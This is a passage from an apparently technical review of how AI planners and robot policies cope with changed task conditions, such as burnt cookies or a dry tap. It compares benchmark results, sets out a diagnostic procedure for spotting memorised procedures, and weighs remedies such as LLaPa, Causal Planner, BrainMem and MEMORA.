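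| Model | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings | Blocksworld only, out of 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 → 31 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 → 39 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 → 12 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 → 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 → 0 |

Familiar words still help, but the best models don't depend on them. Without them, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its successes, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 41%.

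Gemini's reasoning text shows that it consistently identified the puzzle from its structure alone in four of the domains, including Blocksworld, and never did so in the other four. It may therefore have recalled known strategies in the first four despite the strange names. But the strange names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group. If recognition had been raising its score, the loss should have been larger in the domains it failed to recognise.

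Renaming is of limited use in a household test. If "cookies" become "wugs" and "burnt" becomes "having property Q", the planner can no longer use its knowledge that burnt food makes a bad present, so the tester has to add an explicit rule that wugs with property Q must stay out of the baskets. The renamed case then measures whether the planner can follow a stated rule. The result is easier to interpret, but the test no longer covers the common sense that the original case required.

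### Familiar words with different rules

A tester can also keep the familiar words but change what they mean or how they work. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu and colleagues did this by asking models to add in base 9 instead of base 10. The sum 35 + 46 is 81 in base 10 but 82 in base 9, where 10 comes straight after 8. Adding and carrying work the same way in both, so a model with a general method should manage both, while one that has mostly memorised base-10 sums should fail in base 9. Other tasks swapped the starting positions of knights and bishops in chess, or used a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

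Wu and colleagues paired each task with a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer differs between the old and new rules. For addition in base 9, they asked which whole number comes after a given one. A model that says 20 comes after 18 has understood the base, so a wrong sum needs another explanation. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the altered tasks.

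Accuracy also depended on how common the altered condition was. The models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. This pattern is clearer evidence of memorisation than the overall drop. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap in arithmetic but did not close it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an altered task may be harder in itself, which limits what the experiment proves. For example, a musician recalling a melody in a new key may first recall it in the usual key and then shift every note. They also found that models that did well on the usual tasks generally did well on the altered ones, and concluded that reasoning and recitation can coexist.

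Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, compared new words and new rules in a single experiment. Eleven models received short computer programs along with formal rules for running them, and had to predict the result. In one version, unfamiliar symbols from an ancient script replaced the usual ones. In another, familiar symbols traded meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `-` added. These are the results for five reasoning models under one of the two sets of formal rules:

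| Model | Usual meanings | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 100% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 95% | 63% |
| QwQ 32B | 98% | 86% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 95% | 77% | 3% |

In a comprehension check, most models also matched the formal rules to plain-language descriptions almost perfectly. QwQ could therefore read the rules, and it could usually apply them to symbols it had hardly ever seen, but it failed when the symbols already meant something else. Interference from a learned meaning can explain this pattern, but difficulty with unfamiliar material can't.

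Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no interference on these programs, which had a median of 19 lines. On machine-generated programs with a median of 794 lines, its accuracy was 69% with the usual meanings, 47% with unfamiliar symbols and 39% with swapped meanings. A model that avoids interference in a short task may not avoid it in a long one. A household planner that handles one burnt cookie in a ten-step plan should therefore also be tested on a 60-step plan.

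Other results suggest that the weakness persists. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% when problems contradicted known facts, and its written reasoning relied on memorised facts. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) again found that models did especially poorly with swapped and unfamiliar symbols. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested how well six newer models worked out the consequences of altered premises. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best, but all six were far from perfect.

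How a model reasons can also change the result. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that reasoning models answered base-7 sums too hastily by default. Starting their answers with a word such as "Okay" led them to check and backtrack and improved performance by up to 60%, so the models already had a suitable method but weren't using it.

### Robot policies that repeat a motion

Some of the most vivid evidence of memorisation comes from vision-language-action models, which are learned robot policies that turn camera images and an instruction directly into arm movements. Many researchers test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as putting groceries in a basket. The test tasks differ from the training tasks only in slight shifts in where the objects start.

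In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered a task in which a robot was told to put salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, the robot reached for the place where the dressing usually stood and closed its gripper on nothing. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the robot made nearly the same movements as before. Policies that had scored above 90% on the original LIBERO benchmark often fell to zero when objects moved or the task changed.

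Some of these examples are weaker evidence of memorisation than they seem. A robot can't succeed if there is no dressing to pick up, and one given a gibberish instruction might reasonably do the only task it has practised in that scene. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has the best-designed test. It changed the requested item from alphabet soup to tomato sauce when both were present, so the old motion was wrong but the task was still possible. Success dropped nearly to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the soup.

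Fei and colleagues also tried seven kinds of change that kept the goal the same. These are the success rates of two policies:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Lighting | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Background | 92.4% | 78.5% |
| Image noise | 76.7% | 79.4% |
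| Object layout | 77.1% | 70.4% |

OpenVLA-OFT seems fairly robust to new wording, but this is partly because its actions depend little on the instruction. Its success on one group of LIBERO tasks was almost unchanged when the instruction was blank. When *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a generic command such as "do something", a modified version of π0 still completed 62.5% of tasks, but only 5.4% of the Goal tasks, which share a scene and differ in what the robot must do.

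The policies did use the camera images, however. When Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames, success fell almost to zero. Apparently, the images determined which motion the robot produced, and the instruction had little effect.

This is not evidence about household planners. A LIBERO policy trains on demonstrations of the same tasks it is tested on, so it can easily score well by repeating a motion. A general-purpose VLM has probably never seen the kitchen in its test, and any procedure it has memorised comes from text about kitchens in general. A LIBERO failure may also come from the control of the arm rather than the plan.

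Policies have also improved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a score of 87.8% across the LIBERO-Plus changes and 98.2% without them. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) scored 80.0% with the changes and 96.8% without them, and had no extra training for the changes. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) compares each policy's score under disturbance with its own undisturbed score.

### Models that describe the change and then ignore it

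The best sign of a memorised procedure is that the planner describes the scene correctly but still gives the usual steps. Suppose it writes that two of the cookies are burnt and unsuitable as gifts, but its plan includes `place_inside(basket_1, cookie_1)`, where `cookie_1` is one of the burnt ones. It can't have misread the picture or been unaware that burnt cookies are unsuitable.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, measured something close to this with altered mathematics problems and puzzles. One puzzle changes the problem in which a breeding pair of rabbits multiplies according to the Fibonacci sequence. The rabbits are now permanently infertile, so there are only ever two. One reasoning model noted this condition but interpreted it as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

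To separate this error from a misunderstanding, Jang and colleagues had a language model read the opening of each response and judge whether it had taken in the altered condition. They then calculated accuracy for those responses only:

accuracy after understanding = correct responses that took in the condition / all responses that took in the condition

The last column below, calculated from their figures, is the share of all responses that incorporated the condition but still gave a wrong answer.

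| Model | Took in the condition | Accuracy after understanding | Understood but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 84.2% | 74.3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 96.3% | 38.3% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.0% | 66.2% | 27% |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 97.3% | 51.7% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without reasoning | 94.1% | 70.1% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 94.1% | 69.4% | 29% |
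| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 89.3% | 80.0% | 18% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 79.7% | 65.9% | 27% |

Reasoning made Qwen more likely to register the condition but much less likely to act on it. In the base-7 result, by contrast, more checking helped, so a tester should run a planner both with and without extended reasoning.

An "understood but wrong" answer could still be an ordinary mistake. Jang and colleagues looked for stronger evidence of a memorised procedure by comparing each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. When reasoning models answered wrongly, their reasoning became more similar to the original solution as it went on. However, the 80 puzzle questions were based on only ten ideas, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

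A model can also act against what it knows when no obvious habit explains the failure. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, in a text maze with a key and a locked door. They describe three failures in which the model correctly reported, in answer to a separate question, that a direction was blocked, and then chose that direction. They also estimated how much worse each move was than the best move given what the model seemed to believe. This gap averaged 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimate is rough, because the values behind it correctly predicted fewer than half of the model's moves, and Okcu and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't reveal the cause of a failure.

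Planning may be harder than answering questions. On the spatial puzzles in *MindTopo* (2026), every model scored lower on planning than on reasoning. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 49.8% on planning and 59.5% on reasoning. A planner that describes the burnt cookies and then packs them might therefore have lost track of them during a 56-step plan.

No published study seems to have counted this error in household planners. Su and colleagues found plans that treated burnt cookies as suitable gifts, but did not record whether the same models could say that the cookies were burnt and unsuitable. A tester could find out with the method in *From Knowing to Acting* (2026), which sorts each response by whether the model knew the right thing and whether it did the right thing:

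| | Leaves out the burnt cookies | Packs the burnt cookies |
|---|---|---|
| **Identifies them as burnt and unsuitable** | The planner adapted | A memorised procedure is possible |
| **Doesn't identify them as burnt and unsuitable** | The planner was lucky or left out cookies for another reason | The planner misread the picture or lacked the knowledge |

In that study of tool use, the balance between the two kinds of mismatch depended heavily on whether the model reasoned first. Knowing without acting was more common than acting without knowing by 42.6 percentage points in one version of Qwen3-235B, but by only 2.0 points in the version that reasoned first.

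### A diagnostic procedure

The following steps combine these controls, using the gift baskets as the example.

1. **Run matched cases.** Run the normal and changed versions about 20 times each. If the planner often fails the normal version, choose an easier task.
2. **Match the length.** Run a normal task that needs as many steps as the changed one. If the planner fails both equally often, length is enough to explain the drop.
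3. **State the condition.** Add "Two of the cookies are burnt" to one set of runs and an irrelevant sentence, such as "Two of the candles are blue", to another. If only the first sentence helps, the planner had probably missed the condition in the picture.
4. **Check the instruction.** Have several people plan from the same input. If they disagree about the burnt cookies, state the purpose of the baskets and start again.
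5. **Question the model separately.** Show it the same pictures and ask which cookies are burnt and which foods would make a good present. A separate conversation keeps the questions from influencing the plan.
6. **Look for the usual steps.** Among the wrong plans, count only those that put a burnt cookie in a basket. A plan that forgets to walk to the table is wrong for another reason.
7. **Test for forgetting.** Give the planner a normal case with an arbitrary detail to remember, for example that two particular candles must stay on the table. If it forgets the candles as often as it packs the burnt cookies, the problem is keeping track of details in a long plan.
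8. **Move the change to an unfamiliar task.** Have the planner pack metal discs into sample boxes, with two scratched discs that must stay out. State the rule explicitly in both tasks, so that the discs don't have the advantage of a clearer instruction. If the planner leaves out the scratched discs but still packs the burnt cookies, the familiar task itself is probably causing the error.

Suppose a planner succeeds in 18 of 20 normal runs and 5 of 20 changed ones. In nine of the 15 failures it packs burnt cookies in baskets, and in the other six it leaves out a step. The planner does well on an equally long normal task, remembers the candles, and almost always identifies the burnt cookies as unsuitable when asked. When both tasks state the same rule, it handles the scratched discs correctly in 17 of 20 runs but still packs burnt cookies in about half. A memorised procedure is then the best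 explanation for the nine failures with burnt cookies, but the six missing steps need a different explanation.

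## Choosing a remedy that fits the failure

The right remedy depends on why the planner failed. Training a planner to recover from slips won't stop it from packing burnt cookies as a gift, and a reminder about the cookies won't help a planner that leaves out the step of walking to the table.

| What goes wrong | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The planner ignores a stated condition | The description mentions two burnt cookies, and the plan packs them | Single out the condition before planning |
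| The planner misses a visible state | Nobody mentions that the cloth is dirty, and the plan puts it away | Check each object just before using it |
| The planner doesn't foresee a consequence | The robot cuts salad on a board that held raw chicken | Predict or simulate the result of each action |
| The planner fails to recover | A cupboard closes again, and the robot keeps reaching for the plate | Train on disrupted tasks, or store what worked before |

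Researchers have mostly developed these remedies separately and measured them on different tests, so their scores don't form a ranking.

### Singling out a stated condition

The system in *LLaPa* is for planners that receive the condition in the task description but don't act on it. It adds two modules to InternVL2, an open VLM with 8 billion parameters. Suppose the task is to clean a microwave that contains burnt cookies:

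1. A segmentation model, which outlines the objects that match a phrase, marks the microwave, the rag and the cookies in each picture. It leaves out a jar that has nothing to do with the task, even if the jar is prominent.
2. The VLM divides each picture into small patches. A patch gets a weight of 1 if it contains part of a marked object and 0 if it doesn't. LLaPa adds the logarithm of this weight to the patch's attention score, which determines how much the patch contributes. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so marked patches keep their scores. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so unmarked patches contribute nothing.
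3. LLaPa splits the description into sentences. A small classifier compares each sentence with the goal and estimates the probability that it states an unusual condition. The sentence about burnt cookies should score high.
4. LLaPa takes the image regions that match this sentence, condenses them into 16 features per picture, and passes them to the language model with a phrase that introduces them as unusual conditions. The model then writes the plan.

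The classifier learned from CoPlan, the collection of revised plans by Brahman and colleagues, and from part of ActPlan-1K. On the changed cases in ActPlan-1K, LLaPa wrote a correct plan 36.1% of the time:

| System | Correct on changed cases | Correct on normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | 39.8% |
| InternVL2 | 26.1% | 38.2% |
| InternVL2 with PlaSma-style reasoning | 30.2% | 39.0% |
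| LLaPa | 36.1% | 45.2% |

Comparing LLaPa with GPT-4o overstates LLaPa's advantage, because GPT-4o was not trained on the benchmark and the other three systems were. InternVL2 is a fairer comparison. It scored 10 points below LLaPa, and having it reason step by step, in the style of PlaSma, closed 4.1 points of that gap without new modules, which is a good reason to try reasoning first.

### What each part of LLaPa contributes

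The researchers also removed the modules one at a time:

| Version | Correct on changed cases | Correct on normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Without the condition module (steps 3 and 4) | 30.7% | 45.8% |
| Without the reweighting module (steps 1 and 2) | 28.4% | 39.1% |
| "Only SFT" (fine-tuning with neither module) | 20.7% | 37.3% |

The condition module raised scores by 5.4 points on changed cases and lowered them by 0.6 on normal ones, which is the pattern we would want from a remedy aimed at changes. The reweighting module helped with both kinds of case, so it seems to improve the planner in general.

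The earlier formula for plan length supports a similar conclusion. Without the condition module, the formula predicts 35.3% on the longer changed plans from a normal score of 45.8%, but the system reached only 30.7%. With the module, the formula predicts 34.7%, and the system reached 36.1%. The module therefore seems to remove the part of the drop that length can't explain, although the formula is crude.

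The "Only SFT" row appears to describe the same model as the baseline in the first table, InternVL2 with ordinary fine-tuning, but its score differs from the baseline's 26.1% on changed cases. The training data may explain the difference. LLaPa's second training stage used a separate planning dataset, EgoCOT, as well as ActPlan-1K, and the baseline may have used only ActPlan-1K. But if the difference comes from chance variation between training runs, the measured benefit of the condition module could also be chance, because it is exactly the same size. Repeating the training several times would show whether chance explains the difference.

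The module is also sensitive to its settings. Correctness on changed cases was 32.5% with 4 features per picture instead of 16, 26.8% with 64, and 21.5% with 256, which is well below the score without the module. The researchers attribute this to irrelevant detail from the surroundings. Both modules together also improved two other VLMs, raising LLaVA-OV from 30.1% to 39.5% and Qwen2-VL from 32.9% to 41.1% over all cases.

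LLaPa needs the text to state the condition, and the LLaPa paper lists this reliance on full descriptions as a limitation. If the text doesn't mention the burnt cookies, the classifier has no sentence to find. The reweighting could also make matters worse, because it gives less weight to everything the description doesn't name, which would include the cookies.

### Checking for a state that nobody mentioned

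ADAPT is a better fit when the planner misses an object's state, because it checks the object against reference pictures just before the robot acts. However, it worked well only with a specially trained vision-language model.

A cheaper first step is to ask the planner's own VLM a direct question, such as "Is this cloth clean?" If it answers correctly, the system can add the missed state to the task description, for example "The cloth is dirty." That is enough for a planner that handles stated conditions well. If the VLM answers incorrectly, better prompting of the planner is unlikely to fix the problem, and a closer camera view or training pictures would be a better use of money.

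Either kind of check can raise false alarms, so a tester should run it in normal cases too.

### Teaching a model what actions require and cause

Some planners know about the raw chicken and the cutting board but don't connect them. *Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* tries to fix this through training. It presents a test, Causal-Plan-Bench, and a trained model, Causal Planner. The test covers four dimensions, which the researchers illustrate with a load of laundry:

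- **Executability:** what must hold before an action, such as empty pockets before a wash.
- **Effects:** what the action changes, such as whether the stain is gone.
- **Composition:** how the steps depend on each other, such as sorting the colors before washing.
- **Robustness:** what to do when something goes wrong, such as picking up a dropped sock.

Each of the 1,200 questions comes with video clips or a single frame, mostly of people working in places such as kitchens and factories. Questions on executability and effects are multiple choice, with four options. For the other two dimensions, the model writes a short answer, and GPT-5.6-sol scores it using a rubric and a reference answer.

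The robustness questions are the closest to changed cases, and they come in three kinds:

| Question | What the model receives | What it must write |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual outcome | A clip of one step, and a condition that no longer holds | The direct result |
| Corrupted plan | Clips of the earlier steps, and a faulty continuation | The wrong step, the type of error and a repaired sequence |
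| Failure recovery | A clip of one step, and the reason it failed | A way to restore the condition that the step needs |

One video in the collection shows a person taking a red lid off a container and then washing the inside. A counterfactual question could be what happens if the lid stays on, and the answer is that the sponge can't reach the inside. A corrupted plan could list washing the container before opening it, and a recovery question could involve a stuck lid. In all three cases, the model learns from the question that something is wrong, so the test measures how a model handles a problem it has been told about, not whether it would detect a problem on its own.

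Causal Planner starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open VLM, and learns in three stages:

1. It studies 314,000 examples about single steps, which cover preconditions and effects.
2. It studies 686,000 examples with longer sequences, which cover how one step makes the next possible.
3. It practices on about 133,000 robustness questions by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good answers. For each question the model writes 16 answers, GPT-5.6-sol scores them, and the training favors answers that score above the average of the 16.

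### How much the causal training achieved

All scores are out of 100:

| Model | Overall | Executability | Effects | Composition | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 33.23 | 38.67 | 33.00 | 28.10 | 33.13 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.99 | 39.67 | 36.00 | 33.73 | 38.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 | 40.67 | 36.00 | 37.13 | 38.90 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.04 | 46.33 | 39.67 | 42.00 | 44.17 |
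| Causal Planner | 45.28 | 48.00 | 45.33 | 42.60 | 45.17 |
| Human experts | 86.97 | 87.33 | 84.33 | 89.70 | 86.50 |

The human experts came from the ten-person team that helped develop the tasks and rubrics, and only one expert answered each question. Their score shows that informed people can answer the questions, but an ordinary person might do much worse.

Reinforcement learning raised the robustness score from 39.13 to 45.17, a bigger gain than on any other dimension, but part of that gain may only make up for an earlier loss. Mixing all the supervised examples into a single stage, without reinforcement learning, gave a robustness score of 41.93. Splitting them into two stages gave a better overall score, 42.30 against 39.36, but lowered robustness by 2.8 points.

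GPT-5.6-sol annotated the videos, wrote the questions and the model reasoning, supplied the rewards and judged the written answers in the test. Causal Planner may therefore have learned to write answers that GPT-5.6-sol scores highly. When two other models scored the same answers, Causal Planner still beat its untrained version by 11 to 13 points. But they did not score GPT-6 Astra or the version of Causal Planner from before reinforcement learning, so the six-point gain in robustness and the one-point lead over GPT-6 Astra are based only on GPT-5.6-sol's scores.

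Three experts also scored 900 of the written answers. GPT-5.6-sol's scores followed theirs fairly closely, with a rank correlation of 0.835, but were about three points higher on average. Its mistakes included giving credit to repaired plans that left out a necessary state and to recoveries that never checked whether the fix had worked.

On the multiple-choice questions, which are scored without a judge, Causal Planner got 46.67% and GPT-6 Astra 43.00%, a difference of 22 questions out of 600. Causal Planner is about as good as GPT-6 Astra on this test, which is impressive for such a small model.

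It also had the advantage of familiar material. The researchers kept the test videos out of the training set, but the training and test questions come from the same video collections, annotator and templates. Three outside tests better indicate how well the gains carry over to other material. Training raised the average score on them from 53.04 to 57.35, a gain of about 4.3 points, or roughly a third of the 12-point gain on Causal-Plan-Bench. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 60.75. However, one of the three tests, RoboVQA, draws on a collection that also supplied training videos.

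Removing the videos and the information derived from them lowered every score sharply:

| Model | With visual input | Without visual input |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 36.99 | 20.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 38.18 | 19.42 |
| Causal Planner | 45.28 | 22.90 |

Without the videos, accuracy on the multiple-choice questions was between 22% and 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the wording of the questions doesn't reveal the answers. It also counts against the researchers' explanation for the low scores, that leading models mimic likely text, because a model that did only that would have lost little accuracy without the videos. The models may instead misread the videos or draw the wrong conclusion from them, and the test has no matched normal cases that could separate these explanations.

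No robot acted on the answers, either. A model that can explain how to free a stuck lid may still fail to notice that the lid is stuck, or fail to free it at the right moment. Building and checking the dataset with commercial models cost about $70,000, and training took 2,304 GPU hours. Practice on disrupted tasks, as in DynaPlanner, is a cheaper and more direct remedy for a planner that can't cope when a cupboard closes again.

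### Trying out the alternatives

A planner can also test an action before taking it. SIMMER's prompt has the model write down what each step would change. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Planning for Generalizable Agents' Actions*, run alternative actions in a copy of the simulated world. "Counterfactual" here has its philosophical sense of what would happen if the agent acted differently.

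Before the agent acts, a language model lists the things in the scene that matter to the task and draws arrows from causes to effects. If the task is to defeat a skeleton, one arrow runs from the skeleton to the player's health. This diagram goes into the prompt, and the model proposes an action.

The method then compares the proposal with three alternatives: doing nothing, doing the opposite, and a random valid action. If *r* is the reward for the proposed action and *r*′ the reward for an alternative, the score is the average over the three alternatives of

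σ(*r* − *r*′), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The model must revise any proposal that scores 0.5 or less. If the proposal is rated 1 and the alternatives are rated 0, the score is 0.73 and the agent goes ahead. If the proposal is rated 0 and one of the alternatives is rated 1, the score is 0.42 and the model revises the proposal.

This check works less well when an action's benefit comes later. Walking to the sink earns no immediate reward, and neither does standing still, so all the differences are zero. The score is then exactly 0.5, and the model has to reconsider a correct step. Any fault in the reward also carries over to the check. If the reward counts cookies in baskets and ignores their condition, packing a burnt cookie scores higher than all three alternatives.

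Fu and colleagues tested the method in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game with 22 goals such as collecting coal and defeating zombies. The main score is a kind of average success rate that penalizes uneven performance. The method scored 20.4% after a million steps of training and 36.1% after five million. The closest comparable method, which also gives a language model causal knowledge, scored 18.9% and 33.6%. Another method, Achievement Distillation, did better than both after a million steps, scoring 21.8%. Human experts scored 50.5%.

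Both parts of the method seem to help. At a million steps, the score was 16.4% without the causal sketch, 17.8% without the comparison of alternatives, and 15.6% with neither.

The experiment doesn't compare normal with changed cases, and it was run in a game, which is very different from a kitchen. A household robot would also need an accurate simulation of the kitchen as it is now. If someone has turned the water off but it still runs in the simulation, a plan to use the tap will pass the simulated test.

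### When stored experience helps

Many planners start every task from nothing, so they repeat yesterday's mistakes. Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *BrainMem*, add a memory that works with an existing model and needs no training. It has three levels:

- Working memory holds the last five steps, with their results and what the robot is holding.
- Episodic memory records how earlier tasks went and where objects were.
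- Semantic memory holds short guidelines that a language model writes after each task, from successes and from failures.

In one example, a robot without memory has to rinse a lettuce, but it turns the tap on and off and never puts the lettuce in the sink. When the robot has memory, it retrieves the guideline that the food goes into the sink first.

The memory raised success on all four benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 56.3% to 75.0% on household tasks derived from ALFRED, and from 59.0% to 63.3% on tasks in another simulator, Habitat. On the basic household tasks, working memory alone raised success from 64% to 68%, all three levels of memory raised it to 76%, and updating the memory from feedback raised it to 82%. These gains required the model to process about 40% more text.

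After a failure, the agent tries the same task again with guidance, and the lessons go into memory. Only the first attempt counts toward the score. But if the memory builds up during the test, later tasks benefit from extra practice on earlier ones, which the planner without memory doesn't get.

BrainMem's results show that memory helps with ordinary mistakes, but its evaluation contains no changed cases, so it can't show what happens when a stored guideline is wrong because the kitchen has changed. BrainMem lowers each guideline's value over time and deletes those with a low value, but a guideline's age doesn't reliably indicate whether it applies. A robot may go a year without needing "use bottled water when the tap is dry" and then depend on it, while "fill the watering can at the tap" stays fresh through daily use.

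### Familiar tasks and new ones

*MEMORA* (Yu, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) looks more closely at when memory transfers. It builds memories from 45 hours of first-person video of 18 people in their own kitchens. It keeps separate records of places, objects and their states, past actions, and the routines and preferences it infers from repeated behavior.

The planner then wrote plans for 207 tasks that a person had already done on video and 153 that called for something new, such as cutting a potato when the person had only cut mushrooms. The score, from 0 to 1, averages three measures: the order of the actions, the mention of key objects, and the fit with the person's preferences. These are the results for one of the four language models, Qwen3.6-35B:

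| Memory | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.207 | 0.320 |
| Plain text log | 0.314 | 0.386 |
| Graph of objects and events | 0.287 | 0.336 |
| MEMORA without inferred routines | 0.345 | 0.425 |
| MEMORA | 0.338 | 0.450 |

Every kind of memory helped this model. With Gemma-4-31B, however, plans for new tasks were worse with the plain log or the graph than with no memory, while MEMORA beat the planner without memory by 16.4%. Yu and colleagues suggest that long, loosely organized passages bring in irrelevant or conflicting evidence.

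In one of their logs, a planner avoided this. The task was to wash a bowl, and the first search returned a routine for cookware that involved a pot, a spoon and a stove. The planner rejected it because the objects didn't match, searched again and found a routine for washing dishes. It then looked up the actual objects and planned to use the black bowl, the green sponge and the metal drying rack.

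That check would not be enough if the situation had changed. If the water were off, the bowl, sponge and sink would all match the stored routine, but the routine would still be wrong.

The scores also have the faults of other similarity measures, because they compare words in the plan with words in a reference. For familiar tasks, the full version of MEMORA has an advantage because it can search the same consolidated memory that the reference routines and preferences come from. Yu and colleagues ran plans on a humanoid robot for only two tasks, and they describe this as a qualitative check.

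### When memory brings back the wrong procedure

Evidence on outdated memories comes mostly from outside household planning. *Experience Rot* (2026) gave agents experience with software tools and then changed the circumstances. The agents kept their experience in the conversation, a file of notes, notes retrieved by a search, or a reusable script. In all four forms, experience made the final task possible when it was still valid, but lost much of that benefit when it was outdated. Agents that had used a tool more often also relied more on their experience. By the same logic, a robot that has watered the plants from the tap a hundred times may be slower to switch to bottled water than one that has done it twice.

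Outdated memory can still be better than none. *MemTransfer* (2026) tested agents after blocking a route shown in earlier demonstrations. Success fell for every kind of agent, including those with no record of the demonstrations, because the blocked route made the task harder. But agents with full or episodic records recovered about 30% of the time, compared with 11.8% for agents without them. Their memory of the route was outdated, but the rest of what they knew about the building presumably helped them find another way. *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it* (2026) found that a navigating agent with memory did much better than one that only reacted to its senses, as long as the changes were not too large.

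The problem lies more in using a memory without checking it than in the memory itself. A stored procedure can suit the type of task but rely on an assumption that is no longer true, as *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) points out for web tasks. According to *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), most memory systems for robots and similar agents provide the selected experience without checking whether its assumptions about the current state are true.

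*AWAM-0* (2026) describes a robot agent that, sensibly, can use stored procedures to guide its plan but not as evidence of what is in the scene or whether a task is complete. For the houseplants, the memory would supply the usual procedure and its precondition, running water, which the robot would have to confirm before relying on the procedure.

This is simple to test. The robot waters the plants from the tap several times with its memory on. Then the tester turns off the water, puts bottled water on the counter and compares the robot with an identical one whose memory is empty. If the experienced robot does worse, its memory is bringing back the old procedure. A final run with the water back on shows whether the robot keeps using bottled water after a single outage.

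### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Information it needs | Main cost | Effect on normal cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning, with InternVL2 | The condition, in words | Longer answers | Correctness rose from 38.2% to 39.0% |
| *LLaPa* | The condition, in words, and pictures of the objects | Fine-tuning and a segmentation model | Correctness rose from 38.2% to 45.2% |
| ADAPT | A view of the object, and reference pictures | A specially trained VLM and extra checks | Mixed, with some needless delays |
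| SIMMER's foresight prompt | Object states and the rules for each action | Longer reasoning | More error-free plans for ordinary recipes with most models |
| Causal Planner | A million annotated examples | About $70,000 and 2,304 hours of graphics-card time | Not measured separately |
| Fu and colleagues' method | A copy of the current world, and a reward | Extra model calls and three simulated actions per step | Not measured separately |
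| DynaPlanner | The simulator's true state, during training | Generating corrected examples, then a short training run | Not measured |
| BrainMem | Earlier attempts at similar tasks | About 40% more text to process | Success rose from 56.3% to 75.0% with GPT-4o |
| MEMORA | Hours of video from the same home | Building and searching the memory | Plan scores rose from 0.207 to 0.338 with Qwen3.6-35B |

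The "normal cases" for SIMMER, BrainMem and MEMORA are ordinary tasks with no changed version to compare them with. Only step-by-step reasoning, LLaPa and ADAPT have published scores on both normal and changed cases. For the other remedies in the table, a reader can't tell better adaptation from a general improvement in planning.

A remedy often has to be ruled out because it needs information the robot doesn't have. LLaPa needs the owner to mention the problem, and Fu and colleagues' method needs a simulator of the robot's own kitchen. Among the remaining remedies, it makes sense to start with those that need no training. The planner that packed burnt cookies in nine of its 20 changed runs could be told to list the unusual conditions, and what each one changes, before it writes the plan. If the nine failures fall to two and the planner still packs good cookies in the normal version, no training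 is needed. The six plans with missing steps will probably need something else, such as a program that checks each action's preconditions and returns faulty plans to the planner.
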